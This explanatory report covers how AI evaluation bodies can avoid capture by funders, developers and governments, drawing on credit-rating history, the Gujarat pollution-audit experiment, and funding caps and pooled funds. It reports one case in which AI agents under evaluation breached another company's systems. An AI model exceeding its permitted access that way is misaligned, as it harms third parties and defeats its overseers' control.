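# How an independent AI assessment body can guard against capture: funding caps, affiliation mapping, term limits and related safeguards

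## Who assesses AI systems and how an assessor can be captured

An AI assessor is an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or the companies that develop them, without owning either. Laws and company documents also call them evaluators, auditors or verifiers. Some assessors test a model directly, for example to learn whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Others read a developer's internal documents, interview its staff and judge whether its safety claims are justified. Regulators, insurers and others who cannot check the developer's claims themselves rely on the findings that assessors report.

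Outsiders assess AI systems because much of the evidence is confidential. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to assessors and lets them publish their conclusions. Readers cannot see this evidence, so they have to trust that nobody with a stake in the result decided what the assessor examined or published.

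AI assessment is a young field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported that in December 2025 most assessors had only the access of an ordinary user and developers took part voluntarily. Assessors depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers began bringing in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a team such access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

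### The kinds of assessor

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donors provide nearly all of its funding. METR reports that it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier companies, which develop the most capable models. But it does use "significant free tokens" from developers (tokens are the units developers use to measure model usage). Transluce, another nonprofit, also uses philanthropic money to build its evaluation tools.

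Commercial firms charge for similar work. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), clients generally pay fair market value, and no payment may depend on the outcome. Accenture, a large consulting company, entered the market in 2026 through an agreement with Anthropic.

Governments run their own institutes. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). Both have tested models before release.

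The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. The panel's July report covered seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September, the panel announced its first thematic brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

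Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are assessors that a state licenses or designates under new laws in places such as California and Connecticut. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, expect them to range from established firms to individual consultancies. IVO is therefore a legal status that an existing assessor could acquire.

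A designer should identify whom each kind of assessor depends on and so has reason not to offend. A nonprofit depends on its largest donors and the companies that give it access. A commercial firm needs repeat business from its clients. An institute answers to the government of the day. An IVO depends on the agency that designates it, as well as anyone it depended on before designation.

### What counts as capture

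An assessor is captured when an interested party can steer what the assessor examines, concludes or publishes, even if that party has not yet done so. The party may be the assessed company, a rival, a donor or a politician. Because the ability to steer is enough, capture can be established from contracts, budgets and appointment rules, without finding a false result.

Read literally, this applies to nearly every assessor, since any donor can stop giving and any developer can withdraw access. A usable test is whether the assessor could lose that party's support and still finish the work, publish it and continue operating. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar standard in its definition of independent evaluation. Evaluators must be free to exercise judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence, they must be able to run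 and repeat the tests, and their institution must be able to last. An assessor that can publish whatever it likes can still fail the last two conditions if someone else can cancel its computing credits.

Ordinary influence differs from capture and is healthy. A developer that reads a draft and points out a wrong date gives the assessor a reason to change it, which the assessor can reject. This influence becomes capture when the developer also has the right to approve the draft.

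Capture also differs from honest error. An assessor may pick a poor benchmark or misread a log, but such mistakes should sometimes favour the funder and sometimes count against it. If they keep favouring the funder, they probably have another explanation.

Bias is hardest to guard against when a whole profession shares it. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found that evaluators and frontier company staff often move in the same social networks and hold similar views of AI risk, and warn of a "monoculture". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked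 for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a great deal of money into AI safety. A shared outlook can distort findings as badly as a bribe, although nobody can apply it to one report and not the next, and a limit on donations will not remove it.

That distinction weakens when a few donors pay for most of a profession, because they can then choose which outlook gets funded. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the ties around the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. It finds a recurring pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities start evaluator organisations, and staff move among all three. The map doesn't identify any finding that someone altered, but Bak-Coleman's argument doesn't depend on one, because it concerns whether the public can reasonably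 trust the arrangement. METR's conflict-of-interest policy uses a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

A conflict of interest is a reason to look for capture, but it does not prove it. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported links between its panel and donors who had financed AI companies. That leaves open whether those donors could influence what the panel wrote. Dependence on a company does not prove capture either. METR (2026), which needs Anthropic's cooperation to do its work, reviewed one of the company's risk reports in May and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is evidence that a dependent assessor will not always oblige the company, but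 it covers only one review, and Anthropic could still have refused the next.

### Where an outcome can be steered

An assessment is a chain of decisions, and an interested party may need only one of them.

Capture can begin with the choice of what to study, which comes earliest and leaves the fewest traces because a study that nobody commissions produces no finding to suppress. Kalkar and colleagues complain that US laws and bills on IVOs centre on frontier companies and catastrophic risks, which could produce a field that is good at answering developers' questions and poor at helping the hospitals or employers that use AI. People can disagree about how much attention catastrophic risks deserve, but the choice of subject still limits what assessors can find.

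A company can also capture an assessor by controlling the method. If the company selects the metrics and the assessor only confirms the scores, the company has done most of the assessing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the metrics and criteria themselves.

Evaluators fill gaps in an assessment with their own judgement, so it matters who is on staff. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reports that one evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The applicable checklist, from the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard on minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, asks whether evaluation staff work *simultaneously* for the developer or a direct competitor, so the correct answer was no despite the job talks.

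An assessor can learn only what its access allows, and how much of that it can use depends on timing. Kalkar and colleagues note that developers have demanded very short turnarounds. A sound report also has less effect if it appears after a product launch than if it appears a week before.

METR has given an unusually frank account of how its relationships with AI companies affect what it publishes and how it words it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could redact their non-public information or leave the pilot silently before approving its use. METR flagged redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim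 that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR writes that its need for good working relationships shaped both the process and smaller judgement calls, but that it stands by its conclusions. Nothing here suggests that METR made a false statement, but a reader comparing the four companies would have learned less than METR knew.

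### The levers

Five levers reach these decisions: money, access, jobs, appointments and legal status.

Funding influences an assessor mostly through the hope of more funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so agencies could be swayed without a bribe. Donations can create the same dependence even when an assessor has no clients. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two gifts from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress: $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Publishing these figures lets outsiders judge the dependence but doesn't reduce it. Free tokens also create dependence, because an assessor that lost them would have to find cash to replace them.

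AI companies can put pressure on assessors by controlling access to their systems, a form of influence specific to this field. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic says independent evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, which is hard to reconcile with evaluations that run on the company's own systems. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and separated control over a test's design from control over the computing, data, funding and model access it runs on. Teams that controlled only the design never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and the coding relies on public documents. The study also treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but this leaves out the pressure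 that comes with renewal.

A developer can influence individual testers by offering them jobs at several times their salary, without mentioning the report, and these offers will not appear in the assessor's accounts.

Appointments matter most in public bodies. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials at CAISSI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) adds that the institute has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Political involvement is not always a defect, though, because a panel without government backing may be fully independent but have no readers. Tony Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, points out that governments need assessments attuned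 to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence.

Legal status covers licences, mandates, confidentiality agreements and exposure to lawsuits. An agency that can revoke an IVO's designation can use that power to remove an assessor for being inconvenient as well as for being careless. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for protection against retaliatory litigation and for funding that continues after unflattering findings.

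### An invented case

Suppose a nonprofit called Tern gets $6 million of its $10 million budget from one donor. The donor owns shares in Quillon, an AI developer. The grant pays only for research on biological weapons, although Tern's staff are more worried about the coding agents Quillon uses internally.

Quillon gives Tern nine days with its public chat model. The lead tester is discussing a job at Quillon but leaves the conflict form blank, since it covers only current employers. The tests correctly find no serious biological risk. Tern opens its draft by warning that it could not examine the internal agents. Quillon says the passage hints at confidential product plans and asks Tern to shorten it and move it to an appendix. Tern agrees because it wants to be invited back next year. The report comes out two weeks after the launch, under headlines that Quillon has passed an independent safety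 assessment.

Every sentence in the report is true, and repeating the tests would confirm it. Quillon and the donor still determined what the public learned, possibly without ever discussing it with each other.

### Matching safeguards to levers

No single safeguard would have protected Tern. A cap on the donor's share of funding would not have affected the job talks, and a stricter conflict-of-interest form would not have extended access beyond nine days.

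| Safeguard | Lever it addresses | Position among AI assessors at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund: many payers, distributed by a body none of them controls | Money | Kalkar and colleagues propose one for IVOs; US audit oversight already collects mandatory fees |
| Single-source cap: a limit on the share of funding from one source | Money | Rare |
| Affiliation map: a record of ownership, funding and personal ties, used to count connected donors as one | Money, jobs | Fragments in use; METR also refuses gifts made at the direction of frontier company employees |
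| Divided appointment powers and staggered board terms | Appointments | Available to borrow from other fields |
| Disclosure and recusal (removing a conflicted person from the work) | Jobs, personal money | In use; Apollo Research recuses staff with a financial interest |
| Cooling-off period between working for an assessor and for a company it assesses | Jobs | Brundage and colleagues propose it in both directions |
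| Standing adversarial function: a permanent, funded role that looks for faults in the assessor's own work | All five, usually after the event | Kalkar and colleagues propose a related device, a protected reserve for replication |
| Written rights to access and publication | Access | Partly in use; the AI Evaluator Forum asks for more |
| Rules for designation, appeal and protection from retaliation | Legal status | New or proposed |

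Few AI assessors publish a numerical funding cap. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also does paid work for developers, is one that does. Its *We are committed to transparency* limits revenue from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting for them, to 10% of its annual total. If its income were $10 million, developers and these charities could together supply at most $1 million. The rule does not limit other donors, so a single foundation could supply the other $9 million. METR's funding page excludes some sources but states no cap for the rest.

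Much of the design knowledge therefore comes from older fields. Financial auditing and credit rating have the longest record of what happens when the examined party pays the examiner, medicine has detailed rules on personal conflicts, and election law covers donors who split their gifts or route them through other people. AI assessors have borrowed less from these fields than one might expect. AEF-1 has about 19 pages and 39 references, and by Bak-Coleman's count nearly all the references are specific to AI. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months, a question that would have identified an evaluator who had recently left the company under assessment.

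## Deciding who pays for assessments

A funder may be able both to cut off an assessor's funding and to choose which assessor gets the work. A company with both powers can replace a strict assessor with a lenient one. Companies have much less leverage if they must pay regardless and someone else picks the assessor.

| Source of money | Who can stop it | Who chooses the assessor | Position among AI assessors at the end of 2026 |
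|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | The donor, usually at renewal | Donors decide which assessors to fund; the assessor picks its subjects, if developers give it access | Common among nonprofits |
| Fee from the assessed company | The company | The company | Common among commercial firms |
| Voluntary industry pool | Each company, for its own share | The pool's administrator | Proposed |
| Compulsory levy | The legislature | An administrator or regulator, if the law says so | Proposed |
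| Public money | The government or legislature | A public agency | In use at government institutes |
| Endowment | Nobody, once the donor has handed over the capital | The assessor's own board | Available to borrow from other fields |

An assessor funded by gifts doesn't have to bill the company it examines, but the money may still come from the same industry. AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies, raised $7.5 million partly from AI company employees, according to The Decoder. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check a donor's motives, and METR refuses such gifts. Bak-Coleman raises a similar concern about larger donors, many of whom have invested in AI companies, and asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the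 charity behind their evaluators had a name like "Carboniferous Giving". Philanthropic support is also unpredictable and too small to sustain the field, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025).

Public money frees an assessor from companies and donors but exposes it to pressure from the government of the day. An endowment avoids dependence on all three, but a body that spends $10 million a year and draws 4% of its capital annually needs $250 million before it opens. Nobody can then withdraw its funding over an unwelcome report, but that protection also applies if its work is bad.

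### The issuer-pays problem

Most commercial assessment uses the remaining model, in which the assessed company pays. People in finance call this "issuer pays", because the bank or company that issues a security also pays for the security's credit rating.

Before 2008, banks that shopped around among rating agencies got top ratings for securities backed by risky subprime mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues recount that investors relied on these ratings, which collapsed along with the housing market. Agencies with strict analysts lost business to agencies with lenient ones, so they had a financial incentive to be lenient even if no client asked them to be.

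Two studies cited in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggest that the agencies' misjudgement of house prices, which many others shared, does not fully explain their ratings. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued ratings. The gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but honest forecasting errors would not be expected to grow with the value of the client.

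The reforms that followed mostly left the choice of assessor with the company. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to upfront payment, which makes it harder for a bank to withhold a fee but still lets it pick the agency. US laws also restricted the other services that auditors and rating agencies can sell to their clients. The best-known reason for such restrictions is Arthur Andersen, which, according to Koivula and Tlaie, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any field, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, and they tested one themselves.

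### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict, since auditors had to be recertified every two years, could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

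Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 in a treatment group and left 240 under the existing system for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The treatment changed four things:

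1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the audit visit.
4. In the second year only, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

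Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. About 56% of the back-check readings met the legal limits. Auditors falsely reported another 29% as compliant. The pattern was starkest for particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler stacks. Auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks. Auditors also reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean, but only 19% of back-check readings fell in that band.

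The treatment cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Of the particulate readings from treatment auditors, 39% still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at treatment plants than at the others, so the treatment had not simply attracted more honest auditors.

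About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread). Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also raised the estimated reduction, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

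The experiment doesn't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together and the sample was too small to test them separately. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor with a guaranteed fee but no back-checks could still take a side payment. If auditors faced back-checks but plants still chose them, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they couldn't afford to take the measurements.

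The evidence on the accuracy bonus alone is weaker. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Because the bonus began at every treatment plant at once, the estimate assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. The Gujarat results also don't support adopting central payment alone. The researchers expected that plants would still shop for favourable auditors if payment were central but auditors were not assigned.

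### What carries over to AI

The finding about firms that worked under both systems is the most useful for AI because it shows that hiring careful, principled people is not enough if their next contract depends on the company they examine. The old system also had certification and rotation rules, similar to those in many proposals for AI, yet false reporting was still widespread in Gujarat.

The experiment provides less evidence about how to run a permanent fund. The researchers raised the money for the pool and assigned the auditors themselves, so they tested neutral assignment only under an administrator who wanted accurate reports and had no stake in the plants. The experiment leaves open whether polluters would agree to finance such a system and whether an administrator would stay neutral after ten years of lobbying.

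Back-checks can work for some AI assessments. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack, provided the developer keeps the same version available. A judgement that a company's safety argument is adequate is much harder to back-check, because two competent teams may disagree and there is no physical measurement, such as a pollution reading, to compare. Paying assessors for accuracy would therefore suit test results better than overall verdicts. Kalkar and colleagues would bar extra pay for finding more failures. The Gujarat bonus is consistent with that rule, because it rewarded agreement with a second measurement rather than a higher count of failures.

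Random assignment also needs enough assessors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. Far fewer organisations can assess a frontier AI model, and some of them specialise in biology or cyberattacks. Embedded evaluators also need time to learn how a company works, and frequent reassignment would waste that time.

Finally, the plants had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. An honest report on an AI developer will have less effect if nobody is prepared to act on it.

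### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

The most prominent new arrangement in AI has both features that the Gujarat experiment removed. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will try to make models misbehave, test safeguards and assess whether models act as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

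Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company says the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. The assessor, Accenture, also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies therefore do business with each other beyond the evaluation, as Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen did, although here the assessor is the customer.

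The arrangement is issuer-pays, whatever the intentions on either side. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work and has an obvious interest in keeping it, although a company of Accenture's size can survive the loss of a client more easily than a small nonprofit can. It is hard to fault Anthropic for not using a fund that did not exist.

Government policy does not discourage such contracts. Anthropic and other developers signed a White House accord in September, pledging to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord does lack these definitions, so two developers could keep the pledge with assessments of very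 different rigour.

The embedded team from METR, which takes no money from AI companies, will examine the same developer as Accenture. If Accenture's findings are regularly milder than METR's on the same questions, that would be the kind of evidence Strobl and Xia found in credit ratings. The comparison would work only if both assessors published enough detail.

A developer that cannot wait for a fund can still give up some control. It could pay several years' fees into an account that it cannot draw on, and let an outside body decide whether to renew the assessor. Kalkar and colleagues describe a related arrangement in British financial regulation, where the Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review of a firm at the firm's expense. The regulator may appoint the reviewer itself or leave the choice to the firm, but only the first option prevents the firm from choosing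 the reviewer it pays for.

### Pooled funds and neutral assignment

A pooled fund goes further. Companies pay into it in advance under a published formula. An administrator, controlled by neither the companies nor the assessors, picks the assessor and pays for completed work whatever the findings. AI assessors do not yet work this way, but there are three detailed proposals, which differ mainly in whether companies must take part.

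Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary AI Assessment Fund. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or between $10 million and $50 million a year based on their 2025 figures. A nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate any assessor that had worked with one company for a set period. These contributions look small compared with the Accenture arrangement, in which Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year, though that figure includes the cost of building up a new business.

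The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect an opt-in fee from industry and assign auditors to audits. The clearinghouse would be under direct government oversight, even though the paper argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode the independence of federal agencies. To address this, the paper proposes leaving the audits to private firms and having Congress secure a role for agencies in overseeing them.

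Kalkar and colleagues want payment to be compulsory. Their plan covers IVOs. One body would decide which organisations qualify, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the money, assign the work and pay for it. An assignment would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Qualified assessors bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation.
2. A committee whose members serve fixed terms checks each bid for expertise, staffing and security. It compares prices only among bids that pass.
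3. Where several assessors qualify, the committee chooses by rotation or open competition.
4. The company may object if it can document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it cannot name a replacement.
5. The administrator pays at agreed milestones, such as the end of data collection. It does not see the findings, so it cannot reward or punish them.

The plan also sets aside money for repeat tests, which neither the funders nor the original assessor could veto. That reserve could pay for checks similar to Gujarat's back-checks. Unlike the Gujarat researchers, the committee would use its judgement to choose assessors. This should match skills to tasks better, but it also lets the committee quietly withhold work from an assessor it dislikes. A designer could limit that power by screening candidates for competence and conflicts of interest, then drawing lots among those who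 remain.

Neutral assignment has drawbacks even when it works well. Someone must pay the administrator, bidding takes time, and a new assessor must learn systems that its predecessor already knew. A developer that wants a quick test before a launch will find direct hiring easier, so the fund may need a list of approved assessors who can start at short notice.

#### Two working precedents

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, shows that a compulsory fee can work. The law requires public companies and broker-dealers to pay it, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board, and a company that refuses to pay faces legal action. But the fee funds the board, which inspects auditors, and public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The precedent therefore supports using a levy to finance oversight, but it provides little evidence about assigning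 assessors neutrally.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, comes closer to an endowment. Meta pays for it through an irrevocable trust, which received an initial $130 million over six years. The trust holds the contracts with board members, and a separate group of trustees must consent before anyone ends a contract. Meta therefore cannot take back money already in the trust or dismiss a member on its own. Such a trust protects current members better than it protects the institution, because the company can decline to add more money. Kalkar and colleagues note that Meta has topped up the trust periodically and that the board relies on it entirely to continue.

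### Whether neutral assignment makes a cap unnecessary

Under a compulsory levy, a company's share of the funding matters little if the company can neither choose its assessor nor stop paying. Suppose a law requires three developers to provide $100 million a year in proportion to their size, so that they owe $60 million, $30 million and $10 million. A limit of $25 million per company would reduce the total to $60 million. The largest developer would save $35 million, but the assessors would gain almost no independence, because the developer's larger share had given it no say over them.

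If the same payments were voluntary, the largest developer could threaten to leave and take 60% of the budget with it. It would not need to mention any particular assessor, because the administrator could work out which reports would upset it. In that case, it would help to limit the developer's share of the budget, hold a large reserve, or have developers commit to paying for several years.

A fund can also become an assessor's dominant source of income. An assessor that gets $9 million of its $10 million income from the fund is independent of any single developer but depends heavily on the fund's administrator. The Gujarat results suggest that such dependence need not distort findings. In the second year, 12 of the 34 audit firms worked only at treatment plants, so the central pool was their only payer in the study, and reporting at those plants was far more accurate. But that pool belonged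 to people who wanted accurate reports, and an administrator with other aims would have had just as much hold over the auditors.

Neutral assignment can therefore replace a funding cap for companies that pay a compulsory levy, but it does not replace one for voluntary contributors or for donors who support an assessor outside the fund.

### How a fund can fail

#### A captured administrator

A company that pays an assessor directly gains influence over that assessor, but anyone who captures a fund's administrator gains influence over every assessor the fund supports. Kalkar and colleagues would keep companies and IVOs out of the fund's governance, have its accounts independently audited each year, and have a publicly accountable body approve its budget and fees. For efficiency, they would also place the administrator inside the body that designates IVOs. The same organization would then both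 authorize IVOs and supply their work, with only separate governance between the two functions.

The risk of capture begins before the fund opens. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, could bring together the founding members and supply the first money. This creates a risk because whoever writes the first rules can shape later decisions without sitting on any committee.

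Giving public representatives a majority on the board may not be enough to prevent capture either. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) discusses proposals to copy FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US brokers. Public governors outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, yet concerns persist that the public governors' shifting conflicts of interest can pull the board away from public priorities.

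#### Payers who leave

Contributors can leave any opt-in scheme, and a critical report gives them a reason to. Suppose four developers with capital spending of $20 billion, $40 billion, $60 billion and $80 billion join the AI Assessment Fund. At 0.05% of that spending, they contribute $100 million in total. If the largest leaves, the fund loses $40 million, and the other three may well follow because they are paying for scrutiny that their biggest rival now avoids.

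Nguyen and colleagues would tie multiyear funding to model access in the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. This would make leaving harder, but a company could still refuse to renew. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a US standards body in which participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the country. A fund attached to such a body would be most vulnerable while participation was voluntary, which is also when the body would be writing its first critical reports.

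#### Dependence on one industry

A levy stops a single company from withdrawing its funding, but assessors as a group still depend on the AI industry. If contributions follow capital spending, assessors earn more when developers build more, and a finding that persuaded the whole industry to slow down would cut the assessors' own budget. A fixed fee or a reserve built up in good years would reduce this problem. The US audit regulator is less exposed to it because it collects from public companies across the economy.

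Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but not for the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Governments or philanthropy would have to fund that work, and Bak-Coleman's map of donors with AI investments suggests that philanthropic money unconnected to AI may be scarce.

As the market grows, Kalkar and colleagues would charge organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system wants to know its faults before they harm patients, so it has good reason to favour strict assessment of the developer. But when the assessment covers the hospital's own use of the system, the hospital has much the same interest in a lenient result as the developer does.

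## Setting a limit on what one source may give

A single-source cap is meant to let an assessor keep operating if it falls out with its largest funder. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches and recommends charities, faced this problem as it grew with help from a large foundation, Good Ventures. GiveWell's *Balancing support from Good Ventures vs. individuals* (2013) explains that both organisations wanted to be able to part ways if they disagreed strongly enough. If Good Ventures paid for too much of the budget, a split would force GiveWell to downsize, and that prospect alone would make it hard for GiveWell to stay independent.

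Anyone drafting a cap has to decide what counts as funding, which total to compare it with, what percentage to allow and what happens when a source exceeds the limit.

### What counts as funding

A cap on cash alone would miss much of what AI developers give, such as the free tokens METR receives. METR's *FYI*, a fundraising post, lists free model access among the organisation's conflicting incentives. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* reports that five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have offered AVERI credits for using their models.

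An assessor can count in-kind gifts at the price it would have to pay to replace them. Suppose it has $8 million in cash from other sources, and a developer gives it tokens that would cost $2 million at list price. The developer then supplies 20% of a $10 million total, though it gave no cash. The tokens cost the developer less than $2 million to provide, but the assessor would need $2 million to replace them, and that determines how dependent it is. This method does not work for access to an unreleased model, which nobody sells, so an assessor has to protect that access by contract.

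Fees for other work should count too. The US rule for credit rating agencies, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), covers all revenue from a client, minus any rebates, whether or not it relates to ratings. An AI assessor that also sells training or consulting to a developer would need an equally broad definition of revenue.

An assessor should count a three-year grant in equal parts over the three years. Otherwise a $3 million grant looks like heavy dependence in the first year and none in the next two. It should leave conditional pledges out of the total until the donor has to pay, because it could otherwise make its largest donor's share look smaller by counting money it may never receive.

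### Which total to use

The most recent year's revenue is easy to audit, but it can change sharply from one year to the next. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the series Inside the Black Box, reports that the revenue of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood still spent $2.9 million that year. Anyone who supplied $5,000 of the 2024 revenue would have exceeded a 20% cap. A three-year average avoids such absurd results but takes longer to show that donors have left.

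GiveWell measures its cap against projected operating costs instead. These costs were about $21.4 million in 2024, according to GiveWell's *Unrestricted Fund*, so one donor could cover about $4.3 million of a budget that size. With this method, an assessor knows the limit before it starts fundraising, and losing one donor does not push another over it. But a donor's share of projected costs also stays the same when income collapses, and a board can raise the limit by planning a bigger budget. An assessor could use projected costs to decide whether to accept a gift, and average income to monitor how dependent it has become on a donor.

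### Calculating the largest gift

If the cap applies to revenue, the gift itself increases the total. Call the gift *x*, all other income *R* and the cap *c*. The gift's share of the total must not exceed the cap:

*x* / (*R* + *x*) ≤ *c*

Multiplying both sides by the total gives *x* ≤ *cR* + *cx*. Moving the terms in *x* to one side and dividing gives the largest permitted gift:

*x* = *cR* / (1 − *c*)

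If the body has $6 million of other income and a 20% cap, the most it can accept from one source is $1.2 million divided by 0.8, or $1.5 million. Its total income is then $7.5 million, and the gift is a fifth of that.

Now another donor withdraws $2 million. Other income falls to $4 million and the total to $5.5 million, so the same $1.5 million gift makes up 27% of the total. The largest permitted gift is now $1 million. If the assessor had to return the extra $500,000, it would lose $2.5 million instead of $2 million, when it was already short of money.

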